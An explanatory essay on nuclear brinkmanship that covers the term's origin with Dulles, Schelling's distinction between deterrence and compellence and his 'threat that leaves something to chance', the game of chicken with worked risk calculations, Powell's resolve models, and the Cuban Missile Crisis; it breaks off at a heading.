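# Brinkmanship: Using the Risk of Shared Catastrophe as Bargaining Leverage

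## Mutual vulnerability and the problem of a suicidal threat

Brinkmanship is the tactic of deliberately creating or raising a risk of disaster for both sides to make the other side give way. The standard cases come from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other but still quarrelled over issues such as Berlin and Cuba. Neither could gain from a nuclear war, but each could hope that the other feared one more and would concede a point to end a crisis. Economists and political scientists developed a theory of these contests in the 1950s and 1960s. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether governments or companies could gain the same kind of leverage from the risk of an AI catastrophe.

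The nuclear weapons that prompted the original theory are still in place. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *World nuclear forces* reports that nine states held about 12,187 nuclear weapons at the start of 2026. They had deployed roughly 4,012 of these with their forces and kept between 2,100 and 2,200 on ballistic missiles at high alert.

### Where the word came from

In a January 1956 interview in *Life* magazine, John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, described three occasions when he believed American firmness had kept the peace: the end of the Korean War in 1953, the Indochina crisis in 1954, and the 1954–55 confrontation over islands that Taiwan (then usually called Formosa) held off the Chinese coast. He said that "the ability to get to the verge without getting into the war" was "the necessary art" and that a country "scared to go to the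 brink" was lost. Time's *Uproar Over a Brink* collected the reactions that month. Adlai Stevenson, the Democrat who had lost to Eisenhower in 1952 and was running again, accused Dulles of playing "Russian roulette with the life of our nation".

On February 25, Stevenson used a phrase that lasted longer, telling a campaign audience that Dulles was "boasting of his brinkmanship". In Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling* (2017), the arms-control analyst Joshua Pollack traces the coinage to that speech. According to the University of Richmond's *Word of the Week! Brinkmanship* (2025), the Oxford English Dictionary also dates the word to a 1956 *New York Times* story, though people had spoken of being "on the brink of war" since 1829.

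Dulles conceded that nobody could prove mathematically that his threats had worked, but he thought it "a pretty fair inference", in the words Time reprinted. He also called all three episodes "deterrence". Arms Control Wonk argues that the label suits Indochina, where Washington wanted to keep China out, but fits poorly in Korea and Taiwan, where the United States was trying to make China end fighting that had already begun.

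### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence is the use of a threat to stop someone from acting, while compellence is the use of a threat to make someone act or undo an act. Most later writing on brinkmanship builds on the work of the economist Thomas Schelling, who introduced the term "compellence" in his 1966 book *Arms and Influence* because English had no good word for it. *Grand Strategy* (2025), a paper from the think tank Defense Priorities, describes deterrence as protecting the status quo and compellence as trying to change it.

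In "The Art of Commitment," a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling used two cars to explain the difference between deterrence and compellence. If I park across your road, I have done my part, and whether we collide is up to you. If you want to frighten me into moving, you have to drive at me so fast that you can no longer stop and only I can prevent the crash, which is harder to arrange. A compellent threat also needs a deadline, long enough for the other side to comply and short enough to matter, while a deterrent threat can wait forever. The demand can be less clear too, because "go back" doesn't specify how far, as "stop where you are" does.

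The compeller often has to start inflicting the harm and continue until the other side yields, because starting may be the only way to show commitment. The harm must therefore be something the compeller can endure. In a mild example from Schelling, French troops occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy in June 1945, against Allied plans, and President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left. The pressure worked without giving the French a target to attack.

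If the threatened harm is a bomb that will kill everyone present, it may work quite well as a tripwire, because it never goes off if the threat succeeds. Someone who threatens to throw the bomb unless the others leave the room is in a much weaker position, because the others may not believe the threat until the bomb is in the air, when it is too late to leave. A shared disaster is therefore more awkward to use for compellence than for deterrence. Schelling acknowledged that the line between the two kinds of threat blurs. Telling an opponent to stop an overflight or a blockade sounds like deterrence, but it needs a deadline and a first move, as compellence does.

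Deterrent and compellent threats both include an assurance that the harm will not come if the other side complies. "One more step and I shoot" works only on someone who believes that stopping will save him. A government that expects an attack whatever it does has a reason to strike first instead of complying. In deterrence the assurance is easy to believe, because each day that the other side complies and is not attacked confirms it. In compellence, a state that demands a mile of territory has to persuade the other side that it will not go on to demand a second.

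### The secure second strike

China had no nuclear weapons during the three crises Dulles described. Many people in the 1950s assumed that if both sides had them, neither would dare to attack. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer had compared the United States and the Soviet Union to scorpions in a bottle. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, disagreed in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). He argued that nuclear weapons deter nobody if a surprise attack can destroy them on the ground, so deterrence depends on the ability to "strike second".

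Wohlstetter took up the journalist Richard Rovere's claim that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to hold off an enemy with ten thousand missiles. He supposed that the bombers were at ten separate sites, under shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside the crater, and estimated that each bomber would still have only about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving. Surviving the attack was just one of six requirements. A retaliatory force also had to be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the air defences, and destroy targets that the enemy might have sheltered or evacuated.

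A secure second-strike force can survive an attack and destroy the attacker in return. By the late 1960s the United States had one. In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara (1967) listed 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground launchers, 41 submarines carrying 656 more missiles, and about 600 long-range bombers. He said that the forces on alert carried over 2,200 weapons averaging more than a megaton each, and that 400 of these would kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. Deterrence, he said, meant "the certainty of suicide to the aggressor".

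The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* on forces for 1968 to 1972 compared the ten-year cost of a thousand pounds of missile payload on land-based Minuteman missiles and on Polaris submarines. The cost was $4.5 million on Minuteman and $14.2 million on Polaris. For payload that would still work after a heavy Soviet attack, Polaris was cheaper, at $31.8 million compared with $62 million for Minuteman.

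The same memorandum shows that both sides were vulnerable. It estimated that a war in 1971 would kill 28 percent of Americans even if the United States struck first. McNamara observed that the Soviet Union was hardening and dispersing its new missiles, apparently because it feared an American first strike. Mutual assured destruction is the condition in which both sides have a secure second strike, so neither can attack without being destroyed.

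### Why would anyone believe it?

Mutual assured destruction gives each side a strong reason not to launch an all-out attack. It is much less useful to a government that wants to protect an ally or win a dispute. Schelling remarked that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt they would defend France.

West Berlin was the hardest case. It lay deep inside East Germany, and the Western allies could not hold it against a Soviet attack. An American nuclear response would have amounted to national suicide, which made the threat hard to believe (Arms Control Wonk, 2017). If Soviet troops had taken the city, the United States could have accepted the loss, or it could have launched its missiles and lost New York, Chicago and most of the rest of the country as well. Accepting the loss was plainly better. Soviet leaders could work this out in advance,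 so the threat should not have stopped them.

A threat that would ruin the state making it if carried out is hard to make anyone believe. This is the credibility problem, and both sides face it. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, the political scientist Robert Powell (2003) starts from the fact that each state can inflict losses on its adversary that exceed whatever the adversary might gain from a conflict. Since neither can sensibly do so, it is unclear how either could put pressure on the other, and Powell asks why the two arsenals do "not simply cancel each other out".

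Schelling acknowledged that a threat can work even if carrying it out would destroy the threatener, as long as the victim believes it. Pedestrians stop trucks by stepping in front of them, though the pedestrian would come off far worse in a collision. In Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, the London police leave a bomb-maker alone because he carries explosives and they believe he would blow himself up along with them. But a government with a reputation for good sense cannot easily convince its opponents that it would do the same. They will expect it to reconsider at the last moment and find a way to give them "one more chance", a phrase Schelling borrowed from his children.

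Schelling's own answer to this problem was to threaten a *risk* of disaster instead of disaster itself, with the threatener not fully in control of the outcome. On this view, one side may still have leverage when each can destroy the other, because the two may differ in resolve, meaning the largest risk each would accept to prevail.

### The game of Chicken

Game theorists model this kind of standoff as chicken, a dare in which two drivers head straight at each other. A driver who swerves while the other keeps going loses. If neither swerves, both die. If W is the value of winning, L the value of losing and C the value of a crash, and the result is 0 when both swerve, then W > 0 > L > C. Each cell of the payoff table gives driver A's result first and driver B's second.

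| | B swerves | B drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | L, W |
| **A drives straight** | W, L | C, C |

If A knows that B will drive straight, A should swerve, since L is better than C. If A knows that B will swerve, A should drive straight and get W. The same holds for B. When each driver knows what the other will do, the game therefore has two stable outcomes, and in each of them one driver wins and the other gives way. The table does not show which driver will win.

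That is why each player wants to commit first. If A can visibly remove the option of swerving, the top row disappears, and B must choose between L and C and will take L. Schelling called this burning bridges. An army that has destroyed its own line of retreat no longer has to convince anyone that it will fight. He also borrowed a phrase from the law of accidents, where the party with the "last clear chance" to avoid a collision bears the blame for it. In strategy, the advantage often goes to the side that leaves that chance to its opponent. Chiang Kai-shek, Taiwan's leader, did something like this when he moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, one of the islands in Dulles's third crisis. They could hardly have evacuated under fire, so they would have had to fight, and the United States would probably have had to help them.

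The trick can fail because both players can try it. If each commits before noticing the other's commitment, they get C. Even a single commitment fails if the other player does not see it, or sees it and suspects a hidden way out. Schelling thought that when deterrence failed, it was usually because someone believed he had spotted an option that the American government had neglected to close off.

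Even a catastrophic crash does not make the game safe. Suppose that neither driver can commit, so A has to guess what B will do. Driving straight is better on average than swerving if A puts the chance that B will drive straight below W / (W + L − C). With W = 1, L = −1 and C = −10, that threshold is one in ten. If the crash is a hundred times worse, so that C = −1,000, the threshold falls to one in a thousand. It keeps falling as the crash gets worse, but it never reaches zero. A now needs to be far more confident that B will swerve, but also has more reason to be, because B faces the same crash.

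### Avoiding the danger and exploiting it

Both drivers want to avoid a collision, but each wants the other to swerve. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) insisted that such common and opposed interests belong to a single problem. He compared war to a strike, which succeeds without bankrupting the employer and may succeed without taking place. The connection between conflict and common interest was not obvious to every reader. In a 1980 preface, Schelling recalled that John Strachey, a Marxist economist and former minister in Britain's postwar Labour government, told him he had thought the two were separable before reading the book.

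Two governments that face the same disaster can try to avoid it by limiting their arsenals, protecting their forces so that neither is tempted to shoot first, and staying out of confrontations that might escalate beyond their control. Or one of them can exploit the shared danger through brinkmanship, using the other's fear as leverage and letting the danger grow until the other gives way. The two responses are compatible, and the superpowers pursued both.

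A collection of documents on the middle of the Cold War, published by the National Security Archive (2021), shows that both superpowers were seeking a strategic advantage and neither was willing to be inferior, even while they deterred each other. In 1967 the Harvard scientist Paul Doty called mutual deterrence an "unpleasant code by which to live" but added that it had worked. Nuclear-armed states are doing something similar today. SIPRI reports that all nine continued to modernize their arsenals in 2025.

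No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. We would expect this if a common danger makes governments careful, but it could also be that governments took serious risks for advantage and were lucky. Is a shared stake in survival enough to produce restraint when it also gives each side something to threaten?

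## Threatening a risk of disaster instead of disaster itself

A threat of mutual destruction is hard to believe because whoever makes it would have to choose destruction when the moment came. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling looked for a threat that did not depend on that choice. His simplest example was two people in a rowing boat. If one says he will tip it over and drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe him. But if he rocks the boat so that it might tip over, the other has a reason to row.

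A sane person in a boat might accept a small chance of drowning to get his way, so the other passenger can believe that he will run the risk of rocking it. Once the boat is rocking, he never has to decide to drown anyone, because it may tip over even though he doesn't want it to.

A threat that leaves something to chance is a threat to create a risk of disaster that the threatener will not fully control. Schelling's threat has the form "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure." The threatener sets the probability of disaster in advance and then gives up control over whether it happens, which Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven’t got but one more day*, call "a deliberate and controlled loss of control". This differs from merely keeping an opponent guessing. A government that says it might retaliate, depending on how it feels at the time, has admitted that it will make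 the decision itself, and its opponent can guess how a sensible government would decide.

### The climbers on the slope

Schelling used the same idea to redefine the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper towards the chasm, rather than the sharp edge of a cliff. The slope is so irregular that neither the climber nor the onlookers can tell how much danger another step will add. The climber may fall despite his best efforts and drag down the partner roped to him. At the edge of a cliff, he could stand safely and decide whether to jump, and his partner could relax because he would not choose to.

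*The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, a winter 2022–23 article by the political scientists Pauly and McDermott, retells the fuller version from Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966). One climber can frighten the other by stepping closer to the edge, standing on one foot or dancing on loose gravel. Both climbers face the same fall, and the one with less resolve will give way first. Schelling thought the purest real case was a fighter pilot "buzzing" another aircraft by flying so close that the two might collide.

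Schelling used the slope to explain what a small force could do in West Berlin. Suppose the Soviet Union closed the roads to the city and the Western allies sent an armoured column to open them. The column could not defeat the Soviet army, but the fighting might grow into a general war that neither side wanted, and Soviet leaders could end that danger by opening the roads. People often called the American troops in Europe a trip wire, which would either set off a nuclear war or fail to. Schelling thought a better picture was a row of trip wires, each attached to a device that might or might not go off, so that the odds of an explosion rose with each wire the attacker crossed.

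A threat of this kind can also remain credible after an opponent defies it. A government that has threatened certain war must then either start one or show that it was bluffing. If it has threatened a one-in-twenty chance of war, it can run that risk and still have a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding war. Even if war is avoided, the opponent has learned little about whether defiance will be safe next time, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe.

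### How large should the risk be?

Schelling argued against making threats as terrible as possible because threats sometimes fail. The other side may want the prize more than anyone supposed, may already have committed itself, or may not have understood the threat. If threats always worked, the threatener would lose nothing by making them more terrible, since nobody has to carry out a successful threat.

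Suppose each side loses 100 if disaster happens. A challenger who defies the threat and escapes disaster gains 1, and a challenger who complies gets 0. The threatener loses 3 if it concedes. A fraction *p* of challengers will defy the threat no matter what. The threatener arranges for defiance to carry a risk *q* of disaster, and it concedes if disaster doesn't happen.

An ordinary challenger who defies has an expected payoff of (1 − *q*) − 100*q*, which is worse than complying once *q* exceeds 1/101, or about 1 percent. A smaller risk will not make even an ordinary challenger comply.

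The threatener also has an upper limit on *q*. If it makes no threat, every challenger defies and it loses 3. If it makes an effective threat, it loses nothing to the ordinary challengers, who comply, but the fraction *p* still defies. Its average loss is then *p*(100*q* + 3(1 − *q*)). The threat is worth making only if this is no more than 3, so *q* can be at most 3(1 − *p*) / (97*p*).

| Challengers who defy regardless (*p*) | Smallest risk that moves the rest | Largest risk the threatener can bear |
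|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.0% | 100% |
| 20% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| 80% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

When *p*, the share of challengers beyond persuasion, is 20 percent, any risk from about 1 to 12 percent is usable. The threatener does best near the bottom of that range, where its average loss is about 0.8. The overall chance of disaster is then one in 500, because a fifth of challengers defy the threat and each defiance carries a 1 percent risk. The ceiling and floor of the usable range meet when *p* reaches about 76 percent. At 80 percent, the ceiling is below the floor, so no usable threat exists. A threat of certain disaster is worth making only if *p* is 3 percent or less, so lowering the risk makes a threat usable against a much wider range of opponents.

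These results depend on challengers dividing sharply into those who respond to the threat and those who never will. Schelling compared them to burglars who steal for money and burglars who steal for fun, and called the assumption somewhat special. If challengers instead vary in how easily they are deterred, a larger risk will deter more of them, and the threatener may have a reason to exceed the minimum risk. That minimum also rises with what the challenger stands to gain. A challenger who stands to gain 10 instead of 1 will not comply until the risk passes 9 percent. Governments in a crisis don't know these numbers, so a threatener could easily set a risk outside the usable range by mistake.

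Compellence carries a further danger because the threatener often has to start creating the risk before anyone will believe in it. Schelling imagined a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver presses the accelerator to the floor and says he will kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The car may crash in the few seconds the hitchhiker needs to understand and comply. A state faces the same problem over a longer period if it creates a 1 percent risk of war for each week its opponent defies it. The cumulative risk is nearly 10 percent after ten weeks and 41 percent after a year.

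### Where the chance comes from

Schelling's ideal device was a box containing a roulette wheel that would spin once a day and start a total war if it hit the wrong combination. The owner would prove to his opponents that the box would keep running until they met his demands, and that he could not stop it sooner. Governments that don't automate the decision in this way have to rely on less precise sources of risk.

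Accidents are one source of this risk. A long crisis gives more time for something to break or for someone to misread a radar screen, and leaders can increase the danger by mobilizing forces, putting them on higher alert or ordering them to operate near the enemy. In 1988 an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. Pauly and McDermott point out that leaders also raise the risk of an accident when they make their nuclear weapons more mobile and numerous, or do without the locks that prevent unauthorized use.

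Leaders may also give commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons, which makes the outcome depend on more people. Even without such authority, subordinates do things their superiors did not order. Indian commanders have provoked skirmishes with Pakistani forces in Kashmir without instructions from New Delhi. In September 1944 Air Marshal Charles Portal told Arthur Harris, who ran Britain's bombers, to concentrate on German oil and transport. Harris kept bombing cities, and the next month he dropped only 6 percent of his bomb tonnage on oil targets.

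Governments are unpredictable even when everyone follows orders. Schelling observed that a decision in a crisis may depend on who happens to be in the room, whether a particular study is finished and which adviser argues most forcefully, so he doubted that any government has a firm plan for every contingency.

This account has a gap: an accident may destroy an aircraft or even a city, but someone still has to order the all-out attack that follows. As Pauly and McDermott recount, Robert Powell objected in 1985 that Schelling's threat relies on an irrational act, and that if the act is implausible, there is nothing to leave to chance. Pauly and McDermott agree that someone has to give the order, but not that leaders are always rational. They redraw Schelling's slope as a series of ledges. A climber who slips lands on the next ledge down, perhaps hurt, and has to decide what to do there. They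 argue that the uncertainty that produces leverage lies in that decision, so chance can play a role even though leaders still choose.

Psychological research helps explain why the choice is hard to predict. Anger makes people more willing to take risks and more confident of winning, while fear makes them more cautious. People also want revenge on those who have hurt them, even when it gains them nothing. Leaders tend to overestimate their control over events. They also tend to see the enemy as more united than it is, so they may read one officer's mistake as a deliberate attack.

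Diplomats have sometimes openly invoked their own side's anger when making threats. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, Henry Kissinger warned that Washington would not accept Soviet troops in the conflict. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, replied that people in Moscow "have become so angry, they want troops". In 1991 Secretary of State James Baker told Iraq's foreign minister that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, the American people "would demand vengeance". Both men suggested that anger, rather than calculation, might drive their side's response.

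Pauly and McDermott overstate their break with Schelling when they say he discounted human beings. His list of ways a war could start inadvertently included panic, madness, mischief and misread intentions, and he mentioned the emotional limits of decision makers under pressure. But they explain how a leader's own reactions can be a source of risk, which answers Powell better than accidents alone do. Those reactions also make the risk much harder to set at 1 percent, because a president can't decide how angry he will be next week the way he decides how many aircraft to put on alert.

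### When the tactic can work

Schelling's argument and the worked example imply five conditions for brinkmanship to succeed.

1. The risk is real. A government can't raise it by announcing that it was 2 percent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 percent ready today. It has to do something that leaves everyone less sure of keeping control.

2. The other side sees the risk and believes in it. The 1 percent floor applies to the danger as the challenger judges it, while the threatener's ceiling applies to the danger that actually exists. If the challenger notices only a tenth of the real risk, the threatener must create a risk of 10 percent to have the effect of 1 percent. With *p* at 20 percent, that uses up most of its range. A hidden danger gives no leverage at all.

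3. The threatener can raise the risk by degrees. Suppose the hitchhiker's car were perfectly safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to skid off the road at sixty. The driver would have no speed at which to frighten him, since anything slower is harmless and sixty is suicide. Gradual steps also let a threatener who doesn't know the floor approach it from below.

4. The risk falls quickly once the other side complies. Otherwise the other side gives up the prize and stays in danger anyway.

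5. Both sides prefer yielding to disaster. A challenger who would rather crash than comply belongs to the fraction *p* that no threat can reach. A threatener who would rather crash than concede has no credibility problem, and can simply threaten disaster. Yielding must also be possible in practice, which it may not be if the challenger has lost control of its own troops or allies.

The danger must fall when the challenger complies. This is the principle of assurance applied to a risk instead of a deliberate attack, and it is a demanding requirement. Suppose a 5 percent chance of disaster remained even after compliance. Complying would then make sense for the challenger only if defiance carried a risk of at least about 6 percent. The threatener would share the remaining danger, and with *p* at 20 percent its average loss would be about 5.8, nearly twice what it would lose by conceding at the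 start.

A threatener with little control over the danger can make a convincing threat but not a convincing promise to stop. Pauly and McDermott describe a case from 1757, when the French general Montcalm besieged the British at Fort William Henry in the colony of New York. He warned the defenders that once his cannon opened fire, he might not be able to restrain his many Indigenous allies. The British held out for another week and then surrendered on his promise of safe passage. But the warriors had travelled hundreds of miles for plunder, and Montcalm had failed to make the terms clear to their chiefs. As he had warned, he could not restrain them, and they attacked the retreating column, causing dozens of casualties.

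Leaders who pretend to be irrational also have this problem, since an opponent who believes they are mad has no reason to trust them to stop. A threatener therefore needs a danger that is partly out of control while the other side resists but comes back under control when it gives in. Aircraft and ships suit this purpose better than an enraged ally because the threatener can recall them.

### Do great wars start by loss of control?

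Schelling's argument assumes that a crisis can slide into a war that nobody chose. The usual example is the First World War, which many people thought had begun when the statesmen of 1914 lost control to military plans. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023), a roundtable on the article of the same name, revisits the historian Marc Trachtenberg's 1990–91 attack on that belief. Trachtenberg argued that the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, never lost control. After weeks of tense negotiation, he gave up on peace and let events take their course, which was "only an abdication of control". Trachtenberg added that the theory of inadvertent war rested to an extraordinary degree on this one episode.

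The political scientists Jack Levy and Thomas Christensen debated that reading with him in 1991, but more recent work supports him. Quackenbush (2023), in *The problem with accidental war*, writes that modern research traces the war to deliberate choices, though theories of deterrence and bargaining still rely on the idea of accidental war. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) likewise finds few wars that began without policymakers' authorization. Incidents can make a crisis worse, but leaders often hold back, as American officials did after Soviet troops shot down a spy plane over Cuba in 1962.

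One reply is that brinkmanship can work even if accidental wars are rare. In the worked example, a 1 percent risk was enough. If twenty crises each carried that risk, there would be about an 82 percent chance that none led to war, so a record without accidental wars is no surprise. Such a record therefore doesn't refute the theory, but it can't do much to confirm it either.

Another reply drops the claim that leaders must lose control. Even if Bethmann chose to stop trying, other governments could not be sure beforehand that he would. A government that can't predict an opposing leader's choice faces a risk, much as it would with a faulty warning system. Jacques Hymans, who introduced the roundtable, thought that Trachtenberg had independently reached a conclusion similar to Pauly and McDermott's, since all three emphasized individual leaders.

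If war always requires a decision, a leader known for caution creates little danger however many aircraft he sends up, and his opponent can wait him out. In the discussion that Hymans and colleagues published, the political scientist Joshua Rovner raised the possibility that threats of this kind produce neither leverage nor escalation. Pauly and McDermott replied that they agreed in principle with his reasons for doubt but thought the net effect was still unclear. Trachtenberg worried that politicians who believe impersonal forces cause wars can excuse themselves in advance, which weakens the expectation of blame that helps keep them careful.

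## Crises as contests in taking risks, worked through for Cuba in 1962

In most of Schelling's examples, one side creates a risk and the other decides whether to give in. In a real crisis, both sides can hold out, and each tries to frighten the other. Robert Powell built models of this two-sided contest in the 1980s and published a simpler one in 2003. These models help explain how much danger two governments will tolerate, which will back down, and why they enter a crisis at all.

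### Putting a number on resolve

Suppose that a state gains *w* if it wins a dispute, loses *s* if it submits, and loses *d* if disaster happens. If it can win by running a risk *r* of disaster, its average result is *w*(1 − *r*) − *dr*. If it submits, its result is −*s*. Running the risk is worthwhile as long as

*w*(1 − *r*) − *dr* ≥ −*s*

which rearranges to *r* ≤ (*w* + *s*)/(*w* + *d*). The largest risk that satisfies this condition is the state's resolve:

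*R* = (*w* + *s*) / (*w* + *d*)

With *w* = 1, *s* = 1 and *d* = 19, resolve is 2/20, or 10 percent. At that risk, the average result is 0.9 − 1.9 = −1, the same as submitting. The same formula gives the ordinary challenger in the previous section a resolve of 1/101.

Resolve in this sense depends on the stakes and has little to do with courage. If the state lost 3 instead of 1 by submitting, its resolve would double to 20 percent. If instead disaster were twice as bad, its resolve would fall to about 5 percent. Two states with equally destructive arsenals can therefore have very different resolve, which is how Powell explained why the arsenals don't cancel out. A government fighting for its survival loses almost as much by submitting as by being destroyed, so its resolve is close to 100 percent. Powell concluded that even a small nuclear arsenal would probably deter the United States from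 trying to overthrow the regime that owned it.

### An auction in which everyone pays

In Powell's simplest model, the danger rises for as long as a crisis lasts, and each state privately decides how much risk it will accept before backing down. Suppose one state's limit is 3 percent and the other's is 8 percent. If disaster doesn't come first, the crisis ends when the risk reaches 3 percent and the first state backs down. Both states have then run a 3 percent risk, although the winner was willing to run 8 percent.

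Powell compared this to what economists call an all-pay, second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but both bidders pay the second-highest bid. In a crisis, the loser's limit similarly determines how much danger both sides go through.

A state that is sure to lose such an auction has no reason to bid. If one state has a resolve of 10 percent and its rival has 30 percent, and both know it, the first can't outlast the second and does better to give way at the start. Pushing the risk to 5 percent before quitting would only add a 5 percent chance of disaster to the same defeat. The states don't need to know the exact figures, as long as both know which is more resolute.

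A crisis therefore occurs only when each side thinks it might be the more resolute one. As the danger rises and neither quits, each learns that the other is tougher than it expected. Powell also held one state's resolve at 10 percent and varied how tough it believed its opponent was. The risk was low when the opponent seemed weak, rose as the two seemed more evenly matched, and fell again once the opponent seemed clearly stronger.

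### Why a state stops well short of its limit

A state with 10 percent resolve usually keeps the risk well below 10 percent. In Powell's main example, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 percent or less. A state whose own resolve is 10 percent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent.

This is because resolve measures how much risk of disaster a state would accept if avoiding disaster guaranteed a win. In a crisis, taking a little more risk only somewhat raises the chance that the other side will back down. Suppose the state with *w* = 1, *s* = 1 and *d* = 19 must decide whether to quit now or hold on for one more moment. If the opponent quits in that moment, the state is 2 better off than if it had submitted. If disaster strikes, it is 18 worse off. Holding on therefore makes sense only while the opponent is at least nine times as likely to quit in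 the next moment as disaster is to strike.

Early in the crisis this condition may hold, because many possible opponents are weak and will soon quit. The ones who remain are tougher, so the odds get worse. Powell's equations imply that in his example the odds fall to nine to one when the risk reaches about 2.5 percent, so the state quits there. Half the time the opponent has already quit, which brings the average risk down to 1.5 percent.

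The economist Barry Nalebuff used the same kind of reasoning in *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence* (1986) to show that the total risk two states run does not depend on how fast the danger rises, because states care about the risk and not about the time. A state with a risk limit of 2.5 percent will quit after five days if the danger grows by half a percentage point a day, and after one day if it grows by 2.5 points a day. Its opponent adjusts in the same way, so when the danger rises faster, the crisis ends sooner but with the same winner and the same total risk.

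If Nalebuff is right, a government gains nothing simply by making every day of a crisis more dangerous for both sides. But his result assumes that both governments know how fast the danger is rising. If the danger grows by 2.5 percentage points a day but they think it grows by half a point, they will hold on for five days and run a risk of about 12 percent.

The standard model also assumes that neither side can change the pace. In Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025), a state can affect how long the fighting lasts by choosing how much force to use. Evenly matched armies fight longer and have more time to blunder into nuclear war, so a state may attack harder to finish quickly. Military strength has no such role in the standard model, an omission that Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) addresses.

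### When more resolve does not help

In Powell's earlier models, in which states take turns deciding whether to escalate, the more resolute state does not always win. In *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987), the less resolute state sometimes wins, and some states are more likely to escalate against a tougher opponent. Powell found in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988) that a state can even become less likely to win as its resolve increases.

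Reputation is part of the explanation. In the 2003 model, a state that others believe to be tough can push a crisis further, because its opponent expects to lose and will accept less risk. A state with a reputation for toughness may therefore outlast one that has slightly more at stake.

The 1988 paper also found that reducing misperception can make a crisis less stable. The 2003 model may explain how. If a state's rivals wrongly think it is weak, correcting their mistake turns a contest with an obvious favourite into an even one, which is more dangerous.

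Protection against disaster can have a similar effect. Powell wrote his 2003 article after President George W. Bush had ordered a national missile defence, and he modelled such a defence as a reduction in *d*. If a defence halves the expected damage to a state with *w* = 1, *s* = 1 and *d* = 19, its resolve rises from 10 percent to 19 percent. The state will now enter crises it would have avoided and hold out longer in them. If its opponent had been clearly more resolute, the gap between them is now smaller.

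In Powell's calculations for a confrontation between the United States and a very resolute small state, better American defences made a nuclear strike on the United States more likely until they were extremely good. They had to be virtually flawless before an attack became less likely than with no defence at all. The danger rose because the United States used its protection to press harder, not because anyone in the model overestimated the defences.

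### Thirteen days in October

The Cuban Missile Crisis is the usual test of these ideas. In 1962 the Soviet Union began secretly installing about forty nuclear missiles in Cuba. The medium-range missiles could hit Washington, and the longer-range ones could hit most large American cities. The Soviet Union may have had as few as four working missiles at home that could reach the United States, so the deployment greatly increased its striking power. The Americans still remained far ahead.

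Dixit and colleagues argue that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, expected President Kennedy to accept the missiles once they were in place, as Moscow had accepted American missiles in Turkey. Khrushchev had thought Kennedy weak when they met in Vienna in 1961, and the failed American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba that year had reinforced this impression. He planned to travel to New York in late November and use the missiles to force a settlement over Berlin. Powell's model predicts a crisis in this situation, because each leader had some reason to think the other would back down.

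Kennedy learned of the missiles on October 16 from U-2 spy plane photographs. His advisers, known as ExComm, at first discussed only air strikes and an invasion. Several civilians turned against an air strike when they learned that the military chiefs wanted a massive one. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which he announced on October 22. The administration called it a "quarantine" because international law required a declaration of war for a blockade.

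The blockade started a confrontation at sea that might get out of hand. It could not remove the missiles already in Cuba, but Khrushchev could end the danger by taking them home. Marc Trachtenberg found that American officials thought nuclear war could start without anyone calmly deciding to start it. They were willing to accept some of this risk, and they deliberately used it to limit what the Soviets could do. Trachtenberg still doubted that the crisis was brinkmanship, because he took the theory to mean that leaders would be eager to outbid each other in taking risks. Powell replied that the theory does not require eagerness, because leaders may hate raising the risk but hate backing down more.

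The Soviet leadership was less determined than it looked. Its top decision-making body, the Presidium, had decided on October 22, before Kennedy's speech, not to let the crisis lead to war. By October 25 it was willing to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, but it agreed to "look around" for a better deal. In the terms of Powell's auction, it knew that it would drop out eventually and stayed in because the other bidder might drop out first.

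On October 26 Khrushchev offered Kennedy that exchange in a private letter. He then noticed that the American navy had boarded only one freighter, the *Marucla*, and let it go after a quick inspection. The columnist Walter Lippmann had also suggested in print trading the missiles in Cuba for the American ones in Turkey. Khrushchev took both as encouraging signs, and in a second letter, which he made public on October 27, he asked for the removal of the missiles in Turkey as well. Kennedy's restraint had reduced both the danger and the pressure on Khrushchev.

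The blockade had no deadline, which is a weakness in a compellent threat. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned that "a plateau here is the most dangerous thing". On the evening of October 27, the president's brother Robert made the Soviet ambassador an offer and asked for an answer within 12 to 24 hours. If the Soviets withdrew their missiles from Cuba, the United States would promise not to invade the island. It would also remove its missiles from Turkey some months later, if Moscow kept this part secret. Meanwhile, the air force was preparing to bomb Cuba on Monday or Tuesday. On Sunday, October 28, Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles. He seems to have decided this before the offer arrived.

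### How control slipped

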